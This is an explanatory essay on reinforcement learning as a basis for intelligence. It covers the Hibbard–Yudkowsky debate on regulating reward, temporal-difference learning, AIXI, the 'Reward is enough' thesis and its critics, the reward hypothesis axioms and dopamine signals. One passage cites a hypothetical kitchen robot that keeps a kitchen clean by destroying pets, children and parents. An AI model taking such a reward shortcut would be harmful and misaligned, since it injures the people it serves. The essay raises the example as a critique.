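# Reinforcement Learning as the Basis of Intelligence, and Whether Capable AI Can Do Without It

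## What reinforcement learning and reinforcement values are

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward, a number that measures how good or bad the latest result was. The learner may be a program that plays a board game or an animal that looks for food. It tries actions without being shown the right one, and over time it learns to act so that its total future reward is as high as possible. Some researchers hold that intelligence itself rests on this kind of learning. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has argued this since 2001. He concluded that an artificial intelligence's behavior will depend on what its learning rewards, so governments should regulate those rewards for safety.

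Hibbard uses the term "reinforcement values" for what is good or bad according to a learner's reward. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wrote that learning needs such values and that in humans we call them emotions. For animals, he listed eating, reproduction, and avoiding pain and danger.

In May 2003 Hibbard defended the idea on SL4, an online discussion list about the future of AI, against members of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research group. He had started the argument with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which called for a government agency to monitor AI development. By the end of the month, list members had raised many objections. A fundamental one was that Hibbard wanted to regulate reinforcement values, but some AI designs do not rely on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher,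 had made this point the previous December. *Re: FAI and SSSM* (Hibbard, 2002) quotes him as saying that his own design had no positive or negative reinforcement, at least not of the kind Hibbard was describing.

Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that the essence of intelligence is reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is very hard to do well in situations as varied as those humans face, so working designs include many kinds of optimisations that look like something else. "But at base," he wrote, "they are all trying to learn behaviors for satisfying some values."

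On 29 May 2003, after Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation, Hibbard drafted one. Any artefact that learns and can perform more than some number of operations per second (he guessed 10<sup>15</sup>) must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. "Learning" meant only that the system's responses to inputs change over time, so a powerful machine that learned without reward would fall under the rule and, unless exempted, could not comply. Yudkowsky replied that if he were in the business of passing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, which he considered "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered on 30 May 2003 that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

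That last remark is either a bold claim about minds or close to a definition, depending on what the term covers.

### Reward, return and the value estimate

In the technical vocabulary the learner is an agent. At each step the agent is in some situation and takes an action, and its environment returns a reward and a new situation. The rule by which it chooses an action in each situation is its policy. A good policy does not chase the next reward alone. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) sets out, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum of later rewards with the distant ones scaled down:

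return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes next, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. An agent with γ at 0 maximizes only the next reward, while an agent with γ near 1 will go many steps without reward to get a large one at the end.

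The agent cannot know the return in advance, so it estimates it. A value estimate is the agent's prediction of the total reward that will follow from a given situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures long-run performance, and says that an effective agent chooses by value. For example, a chess program might receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Its reward stays at zero throughout the middle game, but a position in which it is a rook ahead has a high value estimate because wins usually follow.

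The word "value" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Hibbard's reinforcement values are what the designer (or evolution) has fixed as good, such as winning or food. Value estimates are forecasts that the agent learns from experience. A regulator could in principle identify the reinforcement values by inspecting the design, but the value estimates exist only once the machine has learned, and they change as it learns more.

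Most methods for learning value estimates use the reward prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect:

error = reward + discount × next estimate − current estimate

After each step the agent moves its current estimate a fraction of the way towards the better-informed figure. The fraction is the learning rate.

Suppose an animal hears a tone (the cue), then waits, then gets food worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 1, and both estimates start at zero. On the first trial, when the animal passes from cue to wait, no reward has come and the wait's estimate is zero, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 and the cue's estimate stays at zero. When the food arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the wait's estimate rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, because the wait's estimate is now 0.5, passing from cue to wait produces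 an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 before the food arrives.

| Trial | Error on passing from cue to wait | Cue's new estimate | Error when food arrives | Wait's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

As the trials continue, both estimates approach 1 and both errors shrink towards zero, so the animal learns nothing from food it fully expects. (With a discount of 0.9, the cue's estimate would settle at 0.9 because the food is one step further away.) If the experimenter withholds the food on the fourth trial, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the wait's estimate falls.

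The example shows a small case of credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions or events caused a later reward. The food comes after the wait, and the learner's prediction of it moves back to the cue one step per trial. This is quick over two steps but slow over two hundred with many irrelevant actions in between. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) ranks credit assignment among the hardest parts of learning to make sequences of decisions. Hibbard (2002), in *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, described the same problem as how to reinforce behaviours when rewards come much later and several behaviours precede them.

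A world model, which is an internal model that predicts what will happen, including the results of actions the agent has not yet taken, can speed up learning. An animal that had learned from the first trial that the cue leads to a wait and the wait leads to food could work out the cue's value immediately by running through the sequence in its head, instead of waiting for the estimate to move back gradually to the cue. World models are optional, however. Engineers distinguish model-based methods, which learn or use such a model, from model-free methods, which adjust estimates or policies directly from experience. Hibbard gave the world model a much larger role because he thought that reasoning develops from it.

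In the example of the tone and the food, the animal only predicts reward and never acts. The example becomes reinforcement learning in the full sense when the estimates guide a choice. Suppose the animal has two levers, one that sounds the tone and one that does nothing. After three trials, the first lever leads to a situation with an estimated value of 0.5, and the second to one with an estimated value of 0. An animal that acts on its estimates will press the first lever.

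### Being scored and being shown the answer

People usually contrast reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which the learner sees examples together with the correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004), Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich give the example of a program that recognizes printed characters. The program must identify which of 95 characters an image shows. The training data include the right answer for each image, and the program adjusts itself to make as few mistakes as possible on images of the same sort.

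One illustration of reinforcement learning is a person with a mobile phone in a place with poor coverage, who walks about while watching the signal indicator. From each reading, the caller learns how good the present spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to go next. Mathematically, an unknown function R(x) gives the reward at each location x, and the task is to find the location x\* where R is highest. The natural measure of failure would be the regret, R(x\*) − R(x), but the caller cannot compute it without knowing x\*.

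The learner therefore has to gather its own data, so it faces a conflict between exploiting what it knows and exploring in case there is something better. It also cannot recognise the best option by looking at it alone, because an option is best only in comparison with others. Someone searching a telephone directory for Adam Smith can stop on finding the name, but a caller looking for the best reception has to try worse spots to learn that they are worse.

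If a program misreads a character and its teacher names the right one, the program can learn the answer from that single example. If the teacher only says "wrong", the program has ruled out one of 95 possible characters, and finding the right one by guessing without repeats would take 48 tries on average. This difference in information is why *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) can describe reinforcement learning as a weaker form of supervised learning, in which a single number replaces an explicit target.

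Learning to predict is a form of supervised learning in which the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, a program guesses the next frame of a film and then compares its guess with the actual frame. Language models are pretrained this way, by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of writing. This training uses no reward, and the program's guess does not affect what comes next in the text, whereas an agent's action changes the situation it meets afterwards.

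### A narrow sense and a broad one

Hibbard often used "reinforcement learning" in a broader sense than the narrow one described so far. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), written in a later round of the argument with Yudkowsky, he insisted that it is "a formal problem statement or paradigm" rather than a particular algorithm, and that it has many solutions nobody has yet found. He counted evolution as an example, because survival and reproduction reinforce genetic mutations, and the scientific method as another, because agreement with experiment reinforces theories. He had already included prediction in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), where he wrote that brains can learn their models of the world as internal behaviours "reinforced by predictive accuracy".

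The first of these extensions has some justification. The word "reinforcement" came from psychology, where Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" of 1911 held that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that is followed by a satisfying result. Barto and Dietterich point out that a reinforcement learner tries alternatives, evaluates them and selects the better ones, and that evolution is based on the same process. They call such processes "selectional", as opposed to "instructional" ones like supervised learning. The wider family can be called selection processes, meaning any that produce variants, test them and keep more of those that did well, whether or not a learner receives a reward. Natural selection is an example, since a population of beetles gets no reward signal and has no value estimates, but the variants that do well leave more copies.

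Prediction, by contrast, falls on the instructional side of that line. Hibbard can still count it as reinforcement learning by relabelling it. Barto and Dietterich grant that any supervised task can become a reinforcement task if a smaller error counts as a larger reward, but they see no clear reason to do this, because the new problem is harder. In general, a reinforcement task can't be converted into a supervised one. So describing a predictor as seeking reward for accuracy reveals little about how it learns, or whether it needed a reward to learn.

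Yudkowsky saw the difficulty. In the 2006 exchange he said that his model of intelligence required more than reinforcement learning, but that Hibbard would take any extra factor he named and claim it as part of the framework. Hibbard answered that it was unfair to refute him with some particular algorithm he had never proposed, and that Yudkowsky should show the whole paradigm to be inadequate. Both complaints seem fair to me<br>

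and they pull against each other: a paradigm that no particular algorithm can refute is also one that predicts very little about any particular algorithm.

Hibbard's broad sense of reinforcement learning does exclude some things, though its limits are unclear. The 2004 paper treats the fast memorising of experiences as a different kind of learning, which a brain design needs in addition to reinforcement. Hibbard also suspected that Yudkowsky's approach did not fit the paradigm, because the wish to prove that a design will never violate certain invariants is hard to reconcile with algorithms that depend on mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". In 2012 he conceded that he had informally used "reinforcement learning" for any agent motivated to maximise a discounted sum of future utility, and said that he tried to keep to the standard usage in his mathematical papers.

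That concession matters because a utility function differs from a reward signal. A utility function scores possible states or histories of the world, and an agent can apply it to the futures its world model predicts without ever receiving a reward signal from the environment. The planning system Yudkowsky had in mind in 2002 counts as reinforcement learning in Hibbard's informal usage but not in the standard one.

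The 2003 answer is easy to defend if selection, prediction and planning all count as reinforcement learning. It is then hard to imagine an intelligent system that learns without it, and banning it really would ban intelligence. But in this wide sense, the thesis gives an engineer almost no guidance on what to build. In the narrow sense, the engineer would know to supply a reward, a way of exploring, and some means of credit assignment. The wide sense is even less useful to a regulator, because it includes text predictors and planners with written goals, which need not have a reward signal to inspect.

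The broad usage of "reinforcement value" created a problem for Hibbard's own rule. The May 2003 draft allowed a learning machine only one initial reinforcement value, human happiness. If accuracy of prediction also counts as a reinforcement value, a machine that starts out learning a world model by prediction breaks the rule. The 2004 paper avoids this conflict by applying the restriction only to behaviours in the outside world and letting predictive accuracy govern the internal model. This is a sensible repair, but it restores the distinction between learning to act and learning to predict that the broad usage had blurred.

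### The three claims

Hibbard's position contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

The first claim is that natural intelligence works by reinforcement. Hibbard cited human brains as proof that reinforcement learning is adequate for intelligence, though he admitted that their algorithms are complex and unknown. In the narrow sense, the claim is that nervous systems carry something like a reward signal, and that what animals and people learn depends on it. Applied to evolution, markets or science, the narrow claim would require a learner that receives the reward, while the broad claim would require only variation, testing and selection.

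A second claim is about computing resources. In a message of 7 June 2006, in the same exchange, Hibbard called reinforcement learning critical to achieving intelligence with "a feasible amount of computing resources", though he added that it is "not the whole answer". This is weaker than saying that intelligence without reward is impossible. On this view, some other method might work in principle but would need far more resources, so the question is how many examples, trials and computations each kind of learning needs.

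The third claim, on which Hibbard's regulation depended, is that capable AI must therefore have reinforcement values, so whoever controls those values controls how safe the machine is. Hibbard granted that nobody could trace the detailed thoughts of an advanced AI, but thought one could still predict that it "will try to satisfy its reinforcement values". Even if brains run on reward, engineers might find another way to build capable AI, and someone may have the resources to use it even if it is less efficient. A designer could also use reward during training and end up with a system whose aims differ from what the reward counted as good. The machine would then have reinforcement values in Hibbard's sense, but those values would not determine what it does.

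## The argument that reasoning grows out of reward-driven learning

Hibbard's case rests on an account of how animals came to think. He gave it in pieces, in list messages from 2002 on and in his 2004 paper, and together they make an argument in four steps:

1. Animals first learned responses. A good outcome, such as food, made the behaviour that led to it more likely, and a bad outcome made it less likely.
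2. Outcomes often come late, after several behaviours, so the animal has to work out which behaviour deserves the credit.
3. In a varied world, an animal can do this well only with a world model that traces effects back to their causes.
4. An animal with a world model can run it forward to events that have not happened yet, which is planning. Reasoning is part of the same model, and language is a way of passing pieces of it from one brain to another.

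In December 2002 Hibbard summed this up by calling planning and goal-based reasoning "emergent behaviors of a robust implementation of reinforcement learning". He later illustrated it with chess players and mathematicians. A player's plan includes the expected causes and effects, so after a loss the player can find the step that failed. A plan that keeps working turns into a fast, unconscious response, which the player can then use as a single step in a longer plan. Hibbard thought consciousness evolved for the same purpose, as the brain's ability to process experiences that are not currently happening.

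The world model would also explain how simple rewards develop into complex desires. Hibbard wrote in May 2003 that a baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and that as the baby's model of her develops, those simple values connect to a rich set of others.

Hibbard cited *What Is Thought?* (2004), a book by the computer scientist Eric Baum, who had also worked on credit assignment in software. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) built programs from modules that each earned credit for its contribution. Hibbard credited Baum with the claim that reinforcement learning is essential to intelligence, and added that reinforcement learning let people who had evolved in the tropics find food and warmth in the Arctic. He also took from the book the idea that evolution did an immense amount of computing before any individual brain began to learn, and left brains with built-in assumptions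 about the world that speed up their learning. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in June 2006 that Baum's thesis was instead Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, and had nothing to do with reinforcement learning. Both readings could be partly right, but the more a brain relies on built-in assumptions, the less it has to learn from reward within its lifetime.

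Few people would dispute that animals learn from outcomes or that outcomes often come late. Brian Tomasik describes a crayfish that learns to avoid the part of its tank where it often gets shocked. Chains of such learning can produce quite complex behaviour without any model of how the world works. He places explicit beliefs about causes at the next level, which only some animals reach.

The step from credit assignment to a world model is weaker. Hibbard wrote in his 2003 critique that "effective and general" reinforcement learning requires a world model. But in the example of the tone and the food, credit moved back from the food to the tone without one, though more slowly than it would have with one.

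It is also unclear how an animal learns its world model. The animal cannot use the model to assign credit until the model is roughly right, so something other than the delayed reward has to correct it first. Hibbard himself proposed in 2004 that the model is corrected according to how accurately it predicts. On his account, the part of the brain that reasons learns mainly by checking its predictions, and reward explains why animals came to have that part.

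### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky told Hibbard in May 2003, "Reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, not the other way around." Bayesian reasoning means giving each of several hypotheses a probability, then raising or lowering it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened. Yudkowsky claimed that an agent that reasons this way, and chooses actions by their predicted effect on its goals, will behave much like an animal that learns from pleasure and pain, although the agent has neither.

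Yudkowsky gave an example in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). An AI has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, and its goal is to make a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it observes that flashes of light come shortly before loud noises. It assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause noises, under which a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time. The AI can make a flash by lighting up the monitor. If a noise has a value of 100 and a flash has a value of −1, the expected value of flashing is 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75, so the AI flashes the monitor.

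No noise follows, because thunder comes from lightning, not from light. We can work out what the AI should now believe by imagining 100 possible worlds. In 76 of them, the hypothesis is right and the flash makes a noise. In 4, the hypothesis is right but the flash happens to make no noise. In the other 20, the hypothesis is wrong and there is no noise. The silence rules out the 76, which leaves 24 worlds, and the hypothesis is right in only 4 of those. Its probability is now 4/24, or about 17%.

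| Failed flashes so far | Probability that flashes cause noise | Expected gain from another flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 75 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 14.8 |
| 2 | 1.0% | −0.06 |

(These figures omit Yudkowsky's small correction for stray lightning.) After two failures the AI stops. Only its belief about causes has changed, though someone watching would say that failure had discouraged it.

The two kinds of learner do behave differently in detail. If a model-free learner's value estimate for flashing also started at 76 and its learning rate were 0.5, each silence would halve the estimate, and it would flash seven times before the estimate fell below the cost of 1. The Bayesian agent gives up sooner because it had expected the flash to work almost every time. A Bayesian agent can also be far more persistent. Yudkowsky considered an AI whose programmers have told it, with 98% confidence, that curiosity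 is useful about once in a thousand tries. After 1,694 failures in a row, the AI would still think the programmers' claim 90% likely, and it would take 8,483 failures to bring the probability down to 1%.

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had shown how Bayesian methods could carry out reinforcement learning, but not that reinforcement learning arises from them. He said that learning came before reasoning in the evolution of brains.

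### What came first and what depends on what

Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that reward-driven learning came before reasoning in animals. In the message that opened the argument in 2002, which Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that positive and negative reinforcement "evolved in the absence of deliberative intelligence". But he denied that a designer has to follow the same route.

The order in which two abilities arose is weak evidence of whether one needs the other. The earliest writing in Mesopotamia consisted largely of accounts, but nobody has to learn bookkeeping before writing a poem. Similarly, reasoning may have evolved because it helped animals assign credit for rewards, but a machine may still be able to reason without rewards.

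Hibbard plausibly explained why a reward-driven learner would benefit from a world model, and why that model would then be useful for planning. If he is right about brains, they show that a system with rewards can come to reason, but not that rewards are necessary, since every reasoning animal studied so far comes from the same evolutionary history.

Yudkowsky's example shows that a predictor with a goal will drop actions that fail and keep actions that work, without a reward signal. It doesn't show where the predictor comes from, because he gave his AI "general reasoning capability", which is what Hibbard was trying to explain. He also didn't show that Hibbard's explanation fails. In his December 2002 reply to Hibbard, he allowed that planning might emerge from reinforcement. He doubted it, but said he had not tried to work out how it could be done.

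He gave one reason for the doubt in that reply. When he wrote a program, he reasoned from abstract design goals to new code rather than just repeating coding behaviours that had been rewarded. He thought any system able to program would have to imagine new actions and judge them by their predicted effects. Hibbard could accept this, because he wanted a world model too. By this point both men were describing an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the ones it values, but they disagreed about which of these two parts produces the other.

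### Prediction and reward in an ideal agent

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, makes it possible to look at the parts separately. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, set it out at length in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI treats the world as a computer program that it cannot see. The program takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. At each step AIXI considers every possible program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far, and gives each policy a score:

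score of a policy = sum over those programs q of 2<sup>−length of q</sup> × reward the policy would collect if q were the world

The length of q is the number of bits in the program, and the reward is the total up to some fixed future time. AIXI follows the policy with the highest score. The factor 2<sup>−length</sup> is a precise form of Occam's razor, since each extra bit halves a program's weight.

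Suppose that only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI in effect gives it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. Going left earns 1 if the shorter program is correct and nothing if the longer one is. Going right earns 10 if the longer program is correct and nothing if the shorter one is. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for going left and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for going right, so AIXI goes right.

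The 80% and 20% come from prediction alone. If a designer replaces the reward with a utility function that counts open doors in the predicted future, the scores for left and right change, but the method of weighing the programs doesn't. If the designer removes the goal altogether, the result is a pure predictor, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. Reward can also work without such a predictor, as in a model-free learner.

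In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) counted Hutter among the researchers who use reinforcement learning as their framework. Hutter's AIXI does maximise reward, but it learns only by ruling out programs that made wrong predictions. The reward only determines how it uses what it has learned, which is close to the design Yudkowsky had described. In the same reply, Hibbard defined reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separable, an engineer can ask whether the means will work with another kind of motive, or with none.

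No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. AIXI shows that prediction and reward are logically separate, but not whether a real machine would have enough computing power to learn one without the other. Hibbard's 2006 claim was about how much computation is needed, so AIXI does not refute it. In a real agent, prediction and reward also affect each other, since the agent's rewards influence where it goes, and where it goes determines what data it learns from.

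### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, four researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind made a case similar to Hibbard's but more ambitious (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Hibbard had explained reasoning by one problem, credit assignment, but Silver and colleagues argued more generally that the natural world is so complicated that any agent that does well in it, by almost any measure, will need many abilities.

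"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is having enough to eat. To keep hunger down, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also needs some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. It has to tell clean dishes from dirty ones and remember where things go. It would benefit from understanding conversation, which can help it predict messes, and from being able to persuade young children to make less mess.

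If this is right, the choice of reward has little effect on which abilities appear. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools or found a company. Their evidence from real systems is narrower. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. It found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, without being given a separate goal for either.

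Silver and colleagues also considered whether prediction could be enough. They argued that it helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no way to choose actions, so prediction alone cannot produce intelligence that pursues goals. AIXI, likewise, could not choose actions without its reward term. But these points show only that an agent needs some standard for choosing, and a utility function would work as well as a reward signal.

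Silver and colleagues make two claims that are easy to confuse. Their hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour can be understood as maximising reward, and they deliberately leave open how the agent works inside. Their conjecture is that a powerful agent that learns from reward by trial and error will develop general intelligence in a rich enough environment. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

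Herbert Roitblat argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success at goals by reward, so saying that maximising reward produces intelligence explains very little. He compared it to the scene in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* in which a candidate for a medical degree, asked why opium causes sleep, answers that it has a sleep-inducing property. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had the same problem when he tried to explain language by reinforcement. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner assumes that some feature of the painting was present when that word earned a reward in the past. Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that the person could just as well have said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch", and Skinner would have assumed a past reward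 for that too.

This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis, which would be hard to refute with any observation. It is less fair to the conjecture, because someone could build the pebble collector and see whether it learns to talk. A different objection to the conjecture, published in TechTalks, is that reward can only select among actions that something else has supplied. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly like a bat. AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules of the game, a way of representing the board and a method for searching through possible moves. Roitblat concludes that most of its intelligence came from people. This is somewhat overstated, since the designers did not supply the openings. He argues more convincingly that a program with so much built in is weak evidence of what reward would achieve without it.

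In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, disputed the examples themselves. He rejected the claim that a robot that maximises cleanliness must develop all the abilities on the list. The robot could keep the kitchen clean for good by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. It would need perception and motor control to do this, but it would not need to persuade children. So even a complex environment does not guarantee the abilities that Silver and colleagues list, because a shortcut may require fewer of them. People can block the shortcut with rules, but then the abilities would result partly from the rules and not from the reward alone.

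Glukhov also argued that a single number cannot capture what real agents care about. A kitchen robot short of time has to trade one aim against another, and someone has to decide how much each matters. Peter Vamplew and colleagues made the same objection in their reply, *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). Silver and colleagues had already noted that one reward can combine several objectives by giving each a weight. But someone has to choose those weights first, because they are part of what defines the reward and the agent cannot learn them from it.

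One of Glukhov's examples seems to weaken his argument. Web-building spiders have poor eyesight and a fine sense of touch, and he says that nobody can weigh the benefits of better eyes against the drawbacks without a common unit. But natural selection makes such trade-offs all the time, with the number of surviving offspring as the common unit.

### Which goals a reward can express

An older claim by Richard Sutton, one of the four DeepMind researchers, underlies this dispute. His "reward hypothesis" holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The hypothesis concerns what rewards can describe, whereas "Reward is enough" concerns which abilities arise when an agent pursues rewards.

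The answer depends on what information the reward can use. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, credit David Abel and colleagues (2021) with showing that some rankings of policies cannot come from any Markov reward. Suppose a guard walks through two rooms and sets the lamp in each to red or green, and he cannot see the first room from the second. The goal is for the lamps to match, so red–red and green–green are both better than either mixture. For red–red to beat red–green, red must earn more than green in the second room. For green–green to beat green–red, green must earn more than red there. These requirements contradict each other, so no Markov reward can produce this ranking.

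Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals reduce to a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles whose outcomes are histories. For the goal to reduce to a Markov reward, these preferences must satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Finding justice and mercy impossible to compare |
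| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Liking apples more than bananas, bananas more than chocolate, and chocolate more than apples |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options does not change their order | Liking apples more than bananas, but a coin toss for banana or chocolate more than one for apple or chocolate |
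| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A ban so absolute that no gain justifies any risk of breaking it |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting the second lamp to match the first |

The first four axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Together they guarantee that some utility function has a higher average for the gambles the agent prefers. One can then define the reward at each step as the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the entire history, and a real agent or observer may be unable to remember enough to compute it.

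The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. If it also holds, the utility of a history breaks up step by step:

utility of (a step, then the rest) = reward for the step + discount for the step × utility of the rest

This is the return from the standard theory, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The guard's goal fails the fifth axiom because he wants the second lamp to match the first, so his preference between red and green reverses with the first lamp's color. Multiplying a difference in value by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or eliminate it, but can't reverse it. A designer could solve the problem by letting the guard see both lamps, so that the reward could depend on both.

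The axioms also make the argument about single rewards more precise. If someone would accept a slightly dirtier floor for a cleaner oven, at rates that satisfy the axioms, one number can express their goal. Glukhov thinks a kitchen robot must know from the start that some acts are bad "absolutely". If that means a clean kitchen can never justify even the smallest risk of killing someone, the rule violates the continuity axiom and no finite reward can express it exactly, although a very large penalty may come close enough in practice.

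### Behaving as if for reward

A reward can describe an agent's goal perfectly without having played any part in how the agent came to pursue it. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs a matching reward from existing preferences, provided they satisfy the five axioms. They also suggest that any system able to achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise reward "at least implicitly". In that sense, a system maximises reward if its problem can be translated mathematically into a reward problem, even if it has never received a reward.

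A system can maximise a reward without learning anything. If a thermostat's reward is minus the number of degrees between the room and the target temperature, the thermostat maximises it quite well, because an engineer designed it to switch the heating on and off. Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, and they say that their hypothesis is meant to be stronger than that. They also mention a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn how. Running helps the gazelle survive, so it fits the hypothesis, but the gazelle did not learn it from rewards in its own life.

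Two chess programs could always choose the same moves despite having been trained differently. One might have learned by playing millions of games and receiving a reward for each win, and the other by predicting the moves in a large collection of grandmasters' games. Both would win equally often, so both would fit the description "maximises wins". If the programmers then started rewarding losses and trained both programs again by the same methods, the first would gradually learn to lose, while the second would keep playing to win because its training doesn't use the reward.

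A regulator who tried to control these programs through their rewards, as Hibbard proposed, could succeed only with the one that learned from its results. For the same reason, showing that people and animals learned their behaviour from reward takes more than observing that they act as if they were maximising something. Researchers have to find a signal in the brain that works as a reward, change it, and see whether what the person or animal learns changes too.

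## Reward in the brain, and what brains learn without it

The best candidate for a reward signal in the brain is dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Most dopamine neurons sit in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Many of their fibres run to the striatum. The striatum is the largest part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions.

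Hibbard took this location as support for his theory. He argued that researchers had observed reinforcement learning in lower brain areas because it is fundamental, and that the higher areas evolved to supply the world model it needs for credit assignment. The evidence supports him on how animals learn to choose their actions, but less so on how they learn what the world is like.

### From the cue to the synapse

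In the standard account, dopamine carries the reward prediction error. Suppose a thirsty monkey hears a tone and gets a drop of juice shortly afterwards. Learning then takes four steps:

1. The tone activates neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which pass signals to the striatum.
2. The striatum's response depends on the strength of the synapses, the connections through which those signals arrive. In some parts of the striatum the response works as a value estimate (how much juice to expect). In others it pushes the animal towards a particular action.
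3. The juice comes or fails to come. If it is more than the monkey expected, the dopamine neurons fire a burst. If it is less, their firing dips below its usual slow rate. If it is exactly as expected, their firing does not change.
4. The dopamine reaches the striatum and changes the synapses that were active just before. A burst strengthens them and a dip weakens them, so the next tone produces a different estimate and a different push.

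The last step is difficult because, as *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) points out, reward always comes after the action, the animal keeps moving and sensing in the meantime, and rewards are rare in nature. The synapses therefore need to keep some trace of their recent activity until the dopamine arrives.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes part of this loop in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. Dopamine there strengthened the response of one type of striatal neuron to whatever the animal had sensed just before. Those neurons then drove the dopamine neurons in a way that matches the error formula, which adds the discounted next estimate and subtracts the current one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant estimate of 1 gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at each step, and a constant estimate of 2 gives −0.2. Consistent with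 this, when the researchers stimulated the striatal neurons for a long time, dopamine firing settled below its baseline, and it settled lower when they stimulated faster.

### The monkey recordings

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) made the theory famous. Wolfram Schultz had recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of fruit juice, and Peter Dayan and Read Montague saw that the firing resembled an error term that computer scientists had devised for learning machines.

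| Situation | Firing at the cue | Firing when juice is due | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice comes without warning | (no cue) | Burst | Positive |
| A familiar cue comes first, then juice | Burst | No change | About zero |
| A familiar cue comes first, then no juice | Burst | Dip | Negative |

In the second situation, the neurons did not fire at the juice, though they should have if dopamine simply signalled pleasure or the presence of juice. In the third, nothing happened outside the monkey at the moment of the dip, so its brain must have predicted both that the juice would arrive and when. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports a closer match from a later task with several steps, in which the firing of monkey dopamine neurons followed the gap between the sum of future rewards and the monkey's prediction of that sum.

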